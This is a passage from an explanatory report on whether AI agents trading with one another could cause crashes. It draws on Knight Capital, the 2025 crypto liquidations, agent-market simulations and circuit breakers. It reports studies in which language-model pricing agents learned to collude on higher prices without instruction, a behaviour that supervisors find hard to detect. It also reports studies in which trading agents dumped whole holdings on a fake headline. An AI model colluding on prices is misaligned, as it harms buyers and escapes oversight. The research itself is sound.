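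In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the on-off switch that had once activated Power Peg, old code that Knight meant to delete at the same time. A technician updated only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check, and nobody noticed.

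When trading opened, the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders after the parent orders had been filled, because the router didn't receive that information from the part of Knight's system that recorded it.

The faulty code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, an average of about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it hadn't meant to buy. In another 74 companies, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own.

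Knight's own trading moved prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half the volume. A firm that has pushed a price up by buying will usually have to sell for less than it paid, because its demand disappears when it stops buying. Knight lost over $460 million, about 7% of the value of the positions. Other investors got better or worse prices depending on which side of the trade they were on.

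#### Missed warnings

The first warnings came an hour and a half before the market opened. Starting at 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of Knight staff. Each mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in the 33 Account, where Knight temporarily held trades that its systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million. Knight's positions grew by almost $2.5 million a second on average, so if most of them went through that account, it would have passed its limit in about a second. But the limit wasn't connected to the router. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise an alarm, and on busy days its figures were late and inaccurate. Because the account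 also held trades from other sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

Detection was therefore only a small part of the halt delay. Knight spent most of the 45 minutes trying to diagnose the fault while the router was still connected to the market. At one point its engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which switched on Power Peg there too and multiplied the faulty orders. They had reasonably suspected the new code because the trouble started the day they introduced it. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the losses without a diagnosis, but Knight had given its staff no guidance on when to do so.

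One of Knight's trading groups already used programs that shut down when their losses passed a limit, but Knight hadn't added a similar control to the router. Since the previous year, a rule had required brokers to stop erroneous orders, including duplicates, before they reached the market. Knight had reviewed its compliance and concluded that it met the rule, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

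Knight Capital had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks was still using artificial data from a weekend test to set prices as the market opened on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It then changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't consider whether other systems could send bad orders for other reasons. According to the SEC, a simple second check of the servers in July 2012 could have prevented the 2012 failure.

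Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. By then the trading firm GETCO had combined with Knight's parent company.

### Forced sales on 10 October 2025

Many crypto traders borrow heavily to trade perpetual futures, which follow the price of a coin and never expire. A trader who deposits $1,000 as security, or margin, might hold $10,000 of bitcoin futures. A 10% fall in bitcoin would wipe out the deposit, so the exchange closes the position shortly before that point, without asking the trader. This is called a liquidation. To close a bet on rising prices, the exchange has to sell.

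On Friday 10 October 2025, President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. The US stock market had already closed, but crypto exchanges trade around the clock. Bitcoin fell to around $105,000 from about $122,000 earlier in the day, and some smaller coins briefly lost more than half their value. CoinGlass, a company that tracks crypto derivatives, counted about $19 billion of liquidations in 24 hours, affecting about 1.6 million accounts. It called this the largest total on record and said the true total was probably much higher, because Binance, the biggest exchange, reported at most one liquidation a second.

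A liquidation can push the price down and so cause the next one. The strength of this feedback depends on how much selling each fall triggers and how much the order book can absorb. Suppose every 1% fall in the price forces exchanges to sell $80 million of positions, and it takes $100 million of sales to push the price down by another 1%. An initial fall of 1% then causes a further fall of 0.8%, which causes one of 0.64%, and so on, until the total reaches 5%. If market makers withdraw and $60 million is enough to move the price by 1%, each fall is a third larger than the one before, until few borrowed positions are left or new buyers arrive. The booksellers' price loop on Amazon had the same structure, except that here prices fall and every round involves actual trades.

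#### No common halt

Any single exchange could have paused its own trading, but nobody had the authority to pause them all. If one exchange had paused alone, its customers couldn't have added margin or reduced their positions while the price kept falling elsewhere, and they might have faced a worse liquidation when it reopened.

Separate markets also produced different prices for the same asset. USDe, a digital token meant to stay close to a dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance while staying much closer to a dollar on other large markets. Some Binance customers used USDe as margin, and Binance valued it at the price on its own order book, so their deposits appeared to lose about a third of their value. At 65 cents, a trader who had deposited $1,500 of USDe to support a position that needed at least $1,100 would have been credited with only $975. The exchange would have closed the position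 even if the trader's bet was doing well.

Binance later said it had paid about $283 million in compensation and would change how it calculated these prices. It denied that the token had started the crash, saying that USDe fell furthest about 15 minutes after the market's low. If those times are correct, the bad price made the damage worse but didn't trigger the crash.

#### Closing out the winners

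In a perpetual futures market, every bet on a rising price has a matching bet on a falling one, and the losers' margin, or deposit, pays the winners. Suppose one trader buys a contract at $100 with a $10 deposit, and another sells it. The deposit covers the buyer's losses only until the price falls to $90. If the price drops to $80 before the exchange can close the buyer's position, the seller has made $20 but the buyer can pay only $10.

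Exchanges keep an insurance fund to cover such gaps. When the fund runs short, many exchanges use auto-deleveraging, forcibly closing winning positions. In the example, the exchange would close the seller's contract at $90 instead of $80, so the seller would earn $10 instead of $20. Exchanges usually start with the traders with the largest profits relative to their margin and the most borrowing.

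Several exchanges did this on 10 October. Tarun Chitra, a researcher on crypto risk, later found from the records of Hyperliquid, an exchange that runs on its own blockchain, that it had closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes. He argued that this was far more than it needed to cover its losses. Exchanges defend the practice as a last resort that keeps them solvent, and they publish the rule in advance. The winners keep part of their profit, which they might lose entirely if the exchange failed.

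The greater harm may fall on traders who weren't betting that the price would fall. A market maker that owns 1,000 coins often sells futures on 1,000 coins, so that gains on one offset losses on the other. If the exchange closes the futures, the market maker still owns the coins in a collapsing market, with no protection. It can sell them, which pushes the price down further, or accept the risk and stop quoting prices to other traders. A rule that protects the exchange can therefore remove some of the buyers the market needs.

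The evidence for that day is weaker than for 2010. No single audit trail covered every exchange, and much of what outsiders know comes from the exchanges themselves or from companies that collect their data. The size of the liquidations is therefore uncertain, and so is the share of the fall they caused, since a threat of new tariffs would have lowered prices even if no one had traded with borrowed money.

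### Different kinds of failure

The harm in the flash crash came from the way different firms' programs reacted to one another. The selling program followed its instructions, the high-frequency traders behaved much as they did on other days, and many firms that withdrew from the share markets were following their own safety rules. So no firm could see the whole problem, and none had a fault to repair. CME could pause trading for five seconds because all E-mini trades went through its exchange.

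In the Knight Capital incident, one firm's program ran out of control. Other traders' reactions affected the size of the loss, but the faulty orders would have continued without them. The firm could have stopped the orders by itself at any time.

The cascade of crypto liquidations followed from the exchanges' rules. Apart from errors such as the mispricing of USDe, their software worked as designed when a customer's margin ran low, so fixing a bug or switching off one trader would not have ended the forced sales. To prevent them, exchanges would have had to change the rules beforehand, for example by allowing less borrowing or liquidating positions more gradually, and each exchange could do that only for its own customers.

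## Whether agent markets could fail the same way

Agents have traded too little with one another for a crash to do much damage so far. The case that one could happen rests on argument, simulation and comparison with finance. The argument has four premises:

1. Agents react alike to the same event, and at the same time.
2. What one agent does reaches the others through a shared price or a shared resource.
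3. The resulting loop runs faster than people can halt it.
4. The harm lasts, or spreads beyond the agents that caused it.

Each premise is necessary. If agents react differently, their actions mostly cancel out. If they share no price or resource, their mistakes stay separate rather than combining into a large one. If the loop is slow, people can stop it, and if the fall soon reverses, it may do little harm.

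### Three energy sellers

Suppose three companies sell electricity to households at 10, 10.2 and 10.4 cents a unit, and agents do all the buying and pricing. Every minute, all the buyers' agents move to the cheapest seller. Each seller's agent raises its price by one cent when the seller has more than half the buyers and cuts it by one cent when the seller has fewer than a fifth.

| Minute | Everyone buys from | A's new price | B's new price | C's new price |
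| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | 10.0 | 10.2 | 10.4 |
| 1 | A, at 10.0 | 11.0 | 9.2 | 9.4 |
| 2 | B, at 9.2 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 8.4 |
| 3 | C, at 8.4 | 9.0 | 9.2 | 9.4 |

After three minutes every price is exactly one cent lower and the cycle starts again. Each minute one seller raises its price and two cut theirs, so the sum of the three prices falls by one cent. If electricity costs the sellers 7 cents, the first sale below cost comes in the ninth minute, and seller A's price reaches zero after half an hour.

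No agent in this market is faulty, and each rule looks reasonable on its own. Households gain at first, but the sellers lose money, and each has to supply the whole market one minute in three and nobody in the other two. A real seller would presumably refuse to sell below cost. Prices would then hover a little above 7 cents, but the buyers would still rush together from one seller to the next.

The slide depends on the buyers moving together. If they instead check prices in three equal groups, one group a minute in rotation, and each group starts out spread evenly across the sellers, only a third of the buyers can move at once. Every agent still follows the same rule, but prices now fluctuate between 9.2 and 11.4 cents indefinitely, because the sellers' increases and cuts balance.

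### Whether agents react alike

Agents are likely to react alike in a model monoculture, where many run on the same or similar models. The most direct evidence comes from share trading. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) a holding in one stock and then showed them a fake headline. All three sold the whole holding. They also sold everything after reading a fake press release that had cost Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes in 2000.

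Wang and Saxena then built a simulated market of agents that made decisions the way the models had. With 400 such agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run, because each agent sold everything in a single order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. The agents could also do harm without an attacker. In a crash the size of the one in 2010, 400 agents that sold as prices fell deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%.

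The experiment suggests that models respond in less varied ways than people, some of whom sell half their shares, wait, or are away from their desks. It doesn't show that models are more gullible, because human traders also fell for the Emulex release, which is why it caused such large losses.

Using several models may add less variety than it seems to. Wang and Saxena cite research in which the stock forecasts of eight language models rose and fell together, and another study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. In a third study, more capable models acted more alike. Similarly, every model that Bansal and colleagues tested as a shopping agent in Microsoft's simulated marketplace favoured the first offer to arrive.

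#### Automated wealth management

A market with fewer models is not necessarily more likely to crash. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated AI agents that manage savings for large numbers of clients. Each agent forms a view of 20 shares, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk every day and trades. Their combined orders move prices, which then feed into the next risk check. The background price movements come from 33 years of returns on large US companies.

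Kohli first worked out how many independent investors the agents amount to when there are very many of them:

effective number = 1 / [(1 − h) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × H)]

Here h is the part of an agent's view that comes from the client's own circumstances, which Kohli set at 0.4. The term ρ is the part of the remainder that all models have in common, estimated at 0.48 from earlier research. H, a measure of concentration, is the sum of the model providers' squared market shares. One provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, which makes H about 0.66. The bracket then comes to about 0.49, so the agents are equivalent to 2.0 investors, however many clients they serve. Because the models would still have in common about half of the part that doesn't come from clients, splitting the market among a huge number of small providers would raise that number only to 3.5, a limit called the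 monoculture floor.

The simulated agents also follow automatic selling rules. Half of them cut their clients' holdings when prices swing more than usual. A client with $6,000 in shares and a target of 12% volatility (a measure of how much prices swing) would sell $3,000 if measured volatility reached 24%. The agents all estimate volatility with the same formula, so many have to sell on the same days. Three in ten agents halve a client's holdings after a 15% loss.

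Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading pushed down the share index in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The fall was at least 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5% and 2.16% when they managed 15%. These figures were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as those for automated advisers with identical views that reviewed each client only once a month, on staggered dates, although the margin of error on that ratio is wide.

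Concentration on a few models made no measurable difference to these falls. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones changed the figure by 0%, give or take 5%. Agents usually buy one company's shares by selling another's, so agents that make the same choices crowd into the same stocks without taking money out of the market. The whole index falls when agents cut their total holdings at once, which the selling rules cause them to do. Giving clients different thresholds and volatility formulas reduced the worst falls by 52%, much as taking turns steadied the energy market.

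Concentration does matter when only one provider goes wrong. Kohli gave one provider's agents a falsely pessimistic reading of the news for five days. The index fell by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of agents and by 0.19% when it was one of ten providers of equal size. When every provider's agents received the same false reading, the index fell by about 1.2% in both cases.

These cascades faded by themselves because, in Kohli's model, each further sale moves the price less than the one before. When Kohli instead made prices fall in proportion to sales and gave every agent a selling rule, the worst falls grew from 3.08% to 10.52% as the agents' share of the market rose from 5% to 20%. The reassuring result therefore depends partly on how prices respond to a rush of orders, which is hardest to know in a new market.

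The simulation advances one day at a time, so it can't reproduce a crash that takes minutes. Its agents follow fixed rules and aren't language models, and no outside traders step in to buy cheap shares. Still, the result is a useful correction to the usual worry about monoculture. In agent markets, shared settings, such as when an agent retries a failed purchase or refills its wallet, may deserve more attention than which company trained the model.

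### Whether one agent's trades reach the others

A serious objection to the comparison with finance is that most of what agents sell to one another is unlike a share. E-mini contracts are interchangeable, so a fund that sells 75,000 of them lowers the value of everybody's holdings. A Finnish translation of a garden-tool manual is useful to one company, and a fall in its price makes nobody else poorer. Nobody has borrowed against a stock of translations, and no exchange will force anyone to sell one.

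Much of this trade is also bilateral. Two agents agree on a price in private messages, so other agents can't see it and react. Most sellers on x402 don't bargain, so a rush of buyers doesn't change their prices. The objection seems right about prices for custom work, which needs bargaining, and for most cheap fixed-price services.

Agents can still affect one another through capacity, even when prices don't change. Suppose three companies sell access to the same AI model, and each can handle 100 requests a second but is handling 70. One fails, and its customers' agents split their 70 requests evenly between the other two. Each now receives 105 a second, more than it can serve. If agents immediately resend failed requests, the overload gets worse. Inference is already a large part of x402 trade, so this case is realistic.

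Cash is another shared resource. PYMNTS describes how treasury agents, which manage companies' cash, could cause payment gridlock if many of them delay payments in response to the same signal. Suppose three companies each hold $100 and each owe $100 to the next in a circle. Each company's agent must keep at least $50 until it receives money, so none of them pays. If any one agent paid anyway, the same $100 would pass round the circle and settle all three debts, and every company would end with the $100 it started with.

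Bilateral prices are also less private than they seem. Payments on a public blockchain are visible to everyone, which is how Ling and colleagues could count them, and an agent could base its next offer on what others have just paid. The two Amazon booksellers had no exchange either, and their programs needed only to read each other's listings.

Agents that trade shares or crypto are plainly connected, because they all face the same prices on an exchange. According to Wang and Saxena, the brokerage Robinhood reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026.

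### Whether people could stop it in time

Agents that run on language models are slower than the trading programs of 2010, but this helps a supervisor only when a loop needs many steps and each step has to wait for the last. The energy market has such a loop, with one step a minute, but an employee with the 35-minute halt delay from the earlier tool-maker example would still step in five minutes after seller A's price had reached zero.

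Recognising the problem may take longer than stopping it. Each energy seller sees its own customers leave and return, which looks like an ordinary price war. In Kohli's simulation, the agents barely changed everyday figures such as the index's volatility, which was 19.5% without them and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market. A supervisor watching volatility would have had no warning.

Even a person who recognises the fault may lack the power to end it. Reid and colleagues point out that failures can arise from interactions between agents that no single organisation's controls cover. If one of the three energy sellers stops changing its prices, the other two continue.

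### Whether the harm lasts

The flash crash reversed within the hour, and people who owned index funds but didn't trade that afternoon lost nothing to it. If a crash among agents reversed as quickly, it would hurt only those trading at the time and would hardly justify redesigning the market. Speed would even help, since buyers' agents would find the bargains sooner.

But prices recovered in 2010 for reasons that may not all apply to agent markets. Traders had a fair idea of what large companies were worth, so they bought when prices looked absurd. An agent offered an unfamiliar dataset for a tenth of yesterday's price can't easily tell a bargain from a worthless file. The exchanges also cancelled the most extreme trades. Nobody can cancel an x402 payment, so the price may recover while the money stays with whoever received it. Recovery didn't help Knight Capital, and it came too late for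 crypto traders whose exchanges had already closed their positions.

A market failure today would cause small losses, because agents still trade little with one another and prepaid wallets cap what each principal can lose. Losses most often spread from one trader to another through borrowing, and an agent that buys a translation for $40 doesn't need to borrow. The harm would spread further if agents managed savings or borrowed to trade, or if a supplier that many businesses depended on failed.

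The four premises hold to different degrees in different markets. These are rough judgements.

| Market | Agents react alike | Shared price or resource | Faster than the halt delay | Harm lasts or spreads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed-price services on x402 | Probably | Capacity only | Yes | Payments are final but tiny |
| Custom work with bargaining | In part | Rarely | Sometimes | Mostly for the two parties |
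| Interchangeable services with changing prices, such as energy or inference | Probably | Yes | Yes, if prices change every minute | Yes, if suppliers fail |
| Shares and crypto | Yes, in experiments | Yes | Yes | Yes, where traders borrow |

The argument is therefore strongest where agents enter markets that already resemble the ones that crashed. For the services that agents now sell one another, an outage or gridlock seems more likely than a price collapse.

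### What the authorities have said

Central banks have focused on the same markets. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, but he named herding as a possible one (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

Warnings have since become stronger. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they responded similarly to the same triggers, and used the phrase "market meltdown", as The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reports. She also doubted that a human could realistically review everything agents do, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related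 tech bets* (2026).

The latest statement is the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report*, published on 26 November 2026. It says that recent incidents have illustrated how hard it is to control both single agents and the interactions among several, and that AI is deepening the links between financial firms through common technologies and providers. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee thinks that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave firms and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent works as its owner intended.

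The committee also considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited so far. In an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator, 80% of firms said they used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% let agents act within set restrictions, 22% had systems with conditional autonomy, and only 2% allowed broad autonomy. These categories overlap. The detailed answers come from 105 firms, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), so 2% is about two firms.

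In the United States, the pressure has come from legislators. Wang and Saxena report that in June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC chair 13 questions that covered herding and correlated decisions by AI trading agents.

Official research on whether agents herd is still at an early stage. The Bank is studying the question with the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and Germany's Bundesbank. One joint project, Logos, puts AI agents in charge of portfolios in simulated markets. The warnings describe reasonable possibilities, but so far they add little to the evidence from simulations like Kohli's.

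### When prices stay calm

In the energy example, the sellers' agents drove prices too low, but they could also settle on prices that are too high and keep them there. Sellers collude when they cooperate to charge more than they could if they competed. People usually collude by talking, but pricing programs may learn to do it from one another's prices alone. Hall spoke about the risk of collusion by AI traders in a 2024 speech, summarised by Regulation Tomorrow (2024), and raised it again this month, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026).

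The best-known experiment appears in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by the economists Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues. Two simulated sellers, each with a cost of 1, set prices using Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running estimate of the long-run profit from each possible action and occasionally tries one at random. Each program saw only the prices both had charged in the previous round. Competing sellers would charge about 1.47, while a single owner of both would charge about 1.92.

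The programs earned between 70% and 90% of the extra profit available from colluding perfectly. A seller made about 0.22 a round under competition and 0.34 under perfect collusion, so capturing 80% of the extra profit meant earning roughly 0.31. The researchers then forced one program to undercut the other. The rival cut its price too, and over the next few rounds both climbed back toward their old prices. This response made undercutting unprofitable, which is evidence that the programs had learned to punish it and hadn't merely failed to find the competitive price.

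The effect weakened with more sellers. Two sellers captured 85% of the extra profit, three captured 64%, and four captured 56%. Learning took about 850,000 rounds in the main setting, which is more than a year and a half at one price change a minute. Costs and customers would surely change in that time. Critics could fairly doubt that anything similar would happen in a real market.

German petrol stations provide some evidence that pricing software can weaken competition. The software became widely available to them in 2017. In the 2020 version of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in their pricing behaviour. Adoption raised margins by 9% on average, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In local markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software. If both did,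 margins rose by 28%, and the increase began about a year after the second adoption.

If the software had simply set better prices, it should also have helped stations without competitors and stations whose competitors didn't use it. The delay fits programs that needed time to learn. However, the researchers couldn't observe the software directly, so they can't rule out that some of it contained rules that discouraged price cuts from the start. Customers would hardly notice either way, because if a station earns 8 cents on each litre, a 28% increase in that margin adds a little over 2 cents to the price.

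Language models don't need the long learning period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds in a market much like Calvano and colleagues'. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, although their instructions told them to seek long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices. Agents told that undercutting a rival usually brings more sales charged less than the others, but still more than the competitive price.

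Agents seem to collude more easily when they are similar. Keppo and colleagues reported in 2026 that similar language-model agents charged 22% more than the competitive price. The gap fell to 10% when some agents were more patient than others, and to 7% when they had different data. Adding more sellers also broke up the collusion, but pairing a large model with a smaller one didn't. So a monoculture could affect ordinary prices a good deal, even though it has little effect on crashes in Kohli's simulation.

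Speed also helps collusion, because it shortens the time in which a seller can profit from cheating. Suppose two sellers each earn $50 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $100 a day until the other matches its price, and then both earn $30. If the other takes a week to respond, the cheating seller gains an extra $350, and its lower earnings afterward take more than two weeks to cancel that gain. If the other seller's agent responds within a second, the gain is less than a tenth of a cent.

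Some features of agent markets make collusion harder. Anyone can list a new seller in an open registry, and many prices are private. But sellers' agents can easily watch posted prices, and when buyers' agents contact only the first few sellers they find, those sellers face little competition.

A supervisor who waits for an alarm will probably miss this kind of failure. Prices hardly move, every payment succeeds, and in Project Deal even people whose agents got worse prices rated their deals as fair. Detecting it requires comparing prices with costs or with prices in a similar market that still has competition. Even then, competition law in the United States and the European Union may not help much, because it mainly forbids agreements, and two programs that have only watched each other's prices may not have made one.

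## How circuit breakers work in financial markets

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6%, and the following year US exchanges adopted the first circuit breakers. Exchanges now use several kinds, and brokers have their own controls. These tools differ in what triggers them, how much trading they stop and how trading resumes.

| Tool | What it measures | What it stops | How trading resumes |
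| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market-wide halt | The fall in the S&P 500 index since the previous close | All US shares and options on them | An auction in each share after 15 minutes, or the next trading day |
| Price band | One share's price against its recent average | Trades outside the band, then all trading in that share | An auction after five minutes |
| Futures pause | How far waiting orders would move the price | One futures contract | Automatically, after a few seconds |
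| Pre-trade limit | The size, price and total value of one trader's orders | Any order that breaks the limit | The trader sends a smaller order, or the broker raises the limit |
| Kill switch | Often nothing, because a person decides | Everything one trader does | A person reconnects the trader |

### Halting the whole market

US exchanges all stop trading at once when the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close, according to the SEC's investor guide, *Stock market circuit breakers*. If the index closed at 5,000 on Monday, Tuesday's thresholds are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000. A fall to 4,650 or 4,350 stops trading for 15 minutes, but only if it happens before 3:25 p.m. A fall to 4,000 at any time ends trading for the day.

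The process is automatic. Every second, the company that calculates the index sends a new value to a central data service. When the value crosses a threshold, the service alerts the exchanges, and each share's home exchange sends a halt message for it. After 15 minutes, the home exchange holds a reopening auction, which collects buy and sell orders and matches them at a single price. Other exchanges wait for that auction before trading the share again. Each of the two lower thresholds can cause only one halt a day, so after a halt at 7% the index can fall almost six more percentage points without triggering another.

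The exchanges have changed the thresholds several times, as described in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges and FINRA wrote with advisers from large trading and investment firms. The 1988 rules set the thresholds in Dow points, starting with a fall of 250 points, or about 12%. Share prices rose so much over the next decade that by October 1997 the threshold, then 350 points, was a fall of only 4.5%. On 27 October, a fall of that size halted trading for 30 minutes. The Dow dropped another 200 points after reopening, and the exchanges closed for the day with the index down about 7%, which most people afterwards considered too small a fall to justify closing.

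In 1998 the exchanges moved to thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%. These were too high to stop trading in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading, because the rules allowed no halt at that level after 2:30 p.m. The exchanges adopted the present thresholds in 2012.

### Price bands on single shares

A price band stops a share from trading at prices far from its average over the previous five minutes. The band is 5% either way for the largest companies and some funds, and wider for most other shares.

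Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $200 over the last five minutes, so nobody can trade them below $190 or above $210. A fund sends an order to sell 50,000 shares at any price. The order book holds bids for 10,000 shares at $196, 15,000 at $192, 5,000 at $190 and 20,000 at $185. The fund sells its first 30,000 shares, but the exchange won't match the other 20,000 with the bids at $185. If new buyers take those shares at $190 within 15 seconds, trading continues. Otherwise all trading in the company's shares stops for five minutes, and an auction follows.

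If the auction price is $194, the fund gets $180,000 more for its last 20,000 shares than it would have got at $185. If the company has just lost its main customer and the auction price is $180, the fund gets $100,000 less. The band delays the sale, which helps the fund only if the low price was temporary.

The bands would have prevented the one-cent trades in Accenture in 2010, but they don't catch a steady slide, because the average falls along with the price. A share that loses 4% every five minutes falls 22% in half an hour without touching a 5% band. The market-wide thresholds don't have this gap, because they are fixed to the previous day's close.

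### Pauses and limits on futures

A futures exchange can act within seconds, as CME did with its five-second pause in 2010, because it controls all trading in its own contract. CME also sets price limits for overnight trading, when the share markets are closed. When the price falls to the limit, trading continues, but nobody can sell below it. In March 2020 the limit on E-mini futures was 5%, and the futures reached it before three of the four market-wide halts that month. Share traders then couldn't tell whether the market was about to open 5% lower or 10% lower. In October 2020 CME widened the overnight limit to 7%. It also agreed to reopen its futures ten minutes into a 15-minute halt, which gives share traders a price to look at for the last five minutes.

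### Limits on a single trader

Pre-trade limits and kill switches apply to one trader at a time. Under the 2010 SEC rule at issue in the Knight Capital case, a US broker that sends orders to an exchange must cap the total credit or capital each customer can put at risk, and must reject orders that are too large or too far from the market price. The broker runs these checks before sending an order, so the halt delay is close to zero.

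Such a limit could have saved Knight Capital most of the more than $460 million it lost when faulty orders built up positions at almost $2.5 million a second. A working cap of $50 million would have stopped its router after about 20 seconds. If Knight had lost the same 7% on those positions, the failure would have cost about $3.5 million.

Setting the cap is harder than enforcing it. A broker that handles a tenth of US share trading needs room for very large orders on a busy day, and it will soon raise a cap that often blocks real customers. Caps also can't stop a group of traders who each stay under their own, as most of the firms that reacted to one another in the flash crash probably did.

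A kill switch cancels all of a trader's waiting orders and refuses new ones. European Union rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have one since 2018. A firm can use it before knowing what went wrong, but the switch doesn't undo trades, so Knight would still have had to sell whatever it had bought by then. The switch can also leave a market maker holding shares that it was about to hedge with futures.

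### Why stop trading at all

The best-known argument for a halt is that it gives people time to think. Traders can find out whether a headline is true, check their data for errors, and ask clients for instructions.

Halts also give buyers time to return. *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (Greenwald and Stein, 1991) explains why buyers disappear even when prices look low. In a fast market, a buyer who sends an order to trade at any price doesn't know what price it will get. A buyer who names a price risks having the order go through just after bad news has made the share worth less. Investors who know what a share is worth therefore wait, and their absence makes the fall steeper. A reopening auction removes much of this uncertainty, because buyers can see how many orders are waiting before they commit.

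Opponents answer that a fast fall is sometimes correct. If a war has just begun, a halt only delays the moment when prices reflect it, and people who need to sell can't. Halts may also leave fewer buyers ready when a fall begins, because a specialist who knows that an exchange will announce a halt has less reason to follow prices all day. Sifat and Mohamad (2020) mention this argument in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* and judge the academic evidence on circuit breakers mixed but slightly unfavourable.

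#### The magnet effect

A circuit breaker may also speed up the fall that triggers it. Suppose the S&P 500 is down 6.5% and a pension fund has to sell $10 million of shares by the end of the day. Without a circuit breaker, the fund might spread the sale over three hours. If it expects a halt at 7%, it has a reason to sell everything now, and so do other funds. Their sales push the index's loss to 7%. Economists call this the magnet effect.

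*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) shows in a theoretical model that traders who fear a halt trade earlier, which can make prices swing more. In a second version, shares trade in a large market and a smaller one, and a halt would stop both. Traders move from the large market to the smaller one, where prices then swing more.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains why the price must fall as a halt approaches, even without panic. Investors can't trade during a halt, however bad the news, so the prospect of one makes shares riskier to own. Some holders sell, and other investors will buy only at a lower price. In the model, prices also swing more as the threshold gets closer, which makes the market more likely to reach it. A halt harms people who trade to reduce their risks, but it can leave investors better off overall when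 much of the trading is irrational speculation.

The researchers tested the model on trades in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article for MIT's business school, that as the market came closer to a threshold, prices swung more, large falls became more likely and trading volume rose. The swings also grew faster near the threshold. These results fit the model, but bad news alone can cause both a large fall and volatile prices, so it is hard to tell from the data how much the circuit breaker added.

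The effect should be stronger when a halt does more harm to the traders caught in it. Waiting 15 minutes is a nuisance, but having to hold shares overnight can be expensive. A threshold that closes the market for the day should therefore have a stronger effect than one that only pauses trading.

### 24 August 2015

The post-2010 rules had their first big test on a Monday morning after Asian markets fell heavily. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints a summary of SEC staff research on that day. SPY, the S&P 500 fund, opened 5.2% below Friday's close and was down 7.8% by 9:35 a.m. Five minutes later it was back above its opening price. In the first 15 minutes, more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies fell at least 10% below Friday's close.

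The market-wide halt never happened, because the official index fell by only 5.2%. The index used prices from each share's home exchange, and on volatile days the New York Stock Exchange opened many shares partly by hand. By 9:35 it had opened shares in only 38% of its companies in the index, and the index still used Friday's closing prices for the rest. If companies that make up half of an index have opened 8% lower and the other half haven't opened, the published index shows a fall of 4%, although the market is probably down about 8%.

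The price bands, by contrast, caused 1,278 halts in 471 securities. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of the halts were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that investors buy and sell like shares. Trading in these products stopped more than three times on average, while about four in five exchange-traded products had no halts.

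Halts can make a fund's price worse by making the fund harder to value. Market makers normally use arbitrage to keep the price close to the value of the fund's holdings. If some of those holdings haven't opened or are themselves halted, nobody can calculate their value, so market makers bid very low or not at all. This can't fully explain that morning, however, because the price of a large fund that follows the Nasdaq 100 index also swung sharply, although all Nasdaq-listed shares opened on time.

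Reopening after a halt caused further problems. Eric Noll, chief executive of the broker Convergex, told an SEC committee that market makers often stayed out of the reopening auctions, according to SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* reports that five-minute halts were sometimes too short for the underlying shares to settle, so some thinly traded funds reopened and soon halted again.

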